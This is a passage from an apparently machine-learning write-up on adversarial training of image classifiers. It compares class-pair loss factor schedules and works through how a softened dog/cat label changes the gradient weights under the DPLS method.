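in its place. At t = 0, every factor is 1 and the accuracy term is ordinary normalized cross-entropy. At t = 0.5, a cat factor of 0.7 becomes 0.85 and a truck factor of 0.1 becomes 0.55. Comparing this with constant pair factors, and with factors that run from full strength down to 1, would show whether the order matters. The comparison would need AutoAttack and several runs, since the factors added only 0.82 points under PGD-20.

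Pair weights can also handle the hardest images in a way that image weights can't. If a photograph might show either a dog or a cat, dropping it also discards the reliable information that it doesn't show a truck. DPLS keeps the photograph but divides the softened part of the label equally, so truck gets as much as cat. Giving that part to cat alone would relax only the dog-cat pair. Suppose the model assigns an attacked photograph 45% to dog, 45% to cat, 8% to horse and 2% to truck, and the label is 80% dog and 20% cat. Cat's weight in the update is then 0.25, compared with 0.45 if the label were entirely dog, while the weights for horse and truck stay the same. On such images the hard pair gets less weight than under ordinary cross-entropy, whereas SPAT would give it more.
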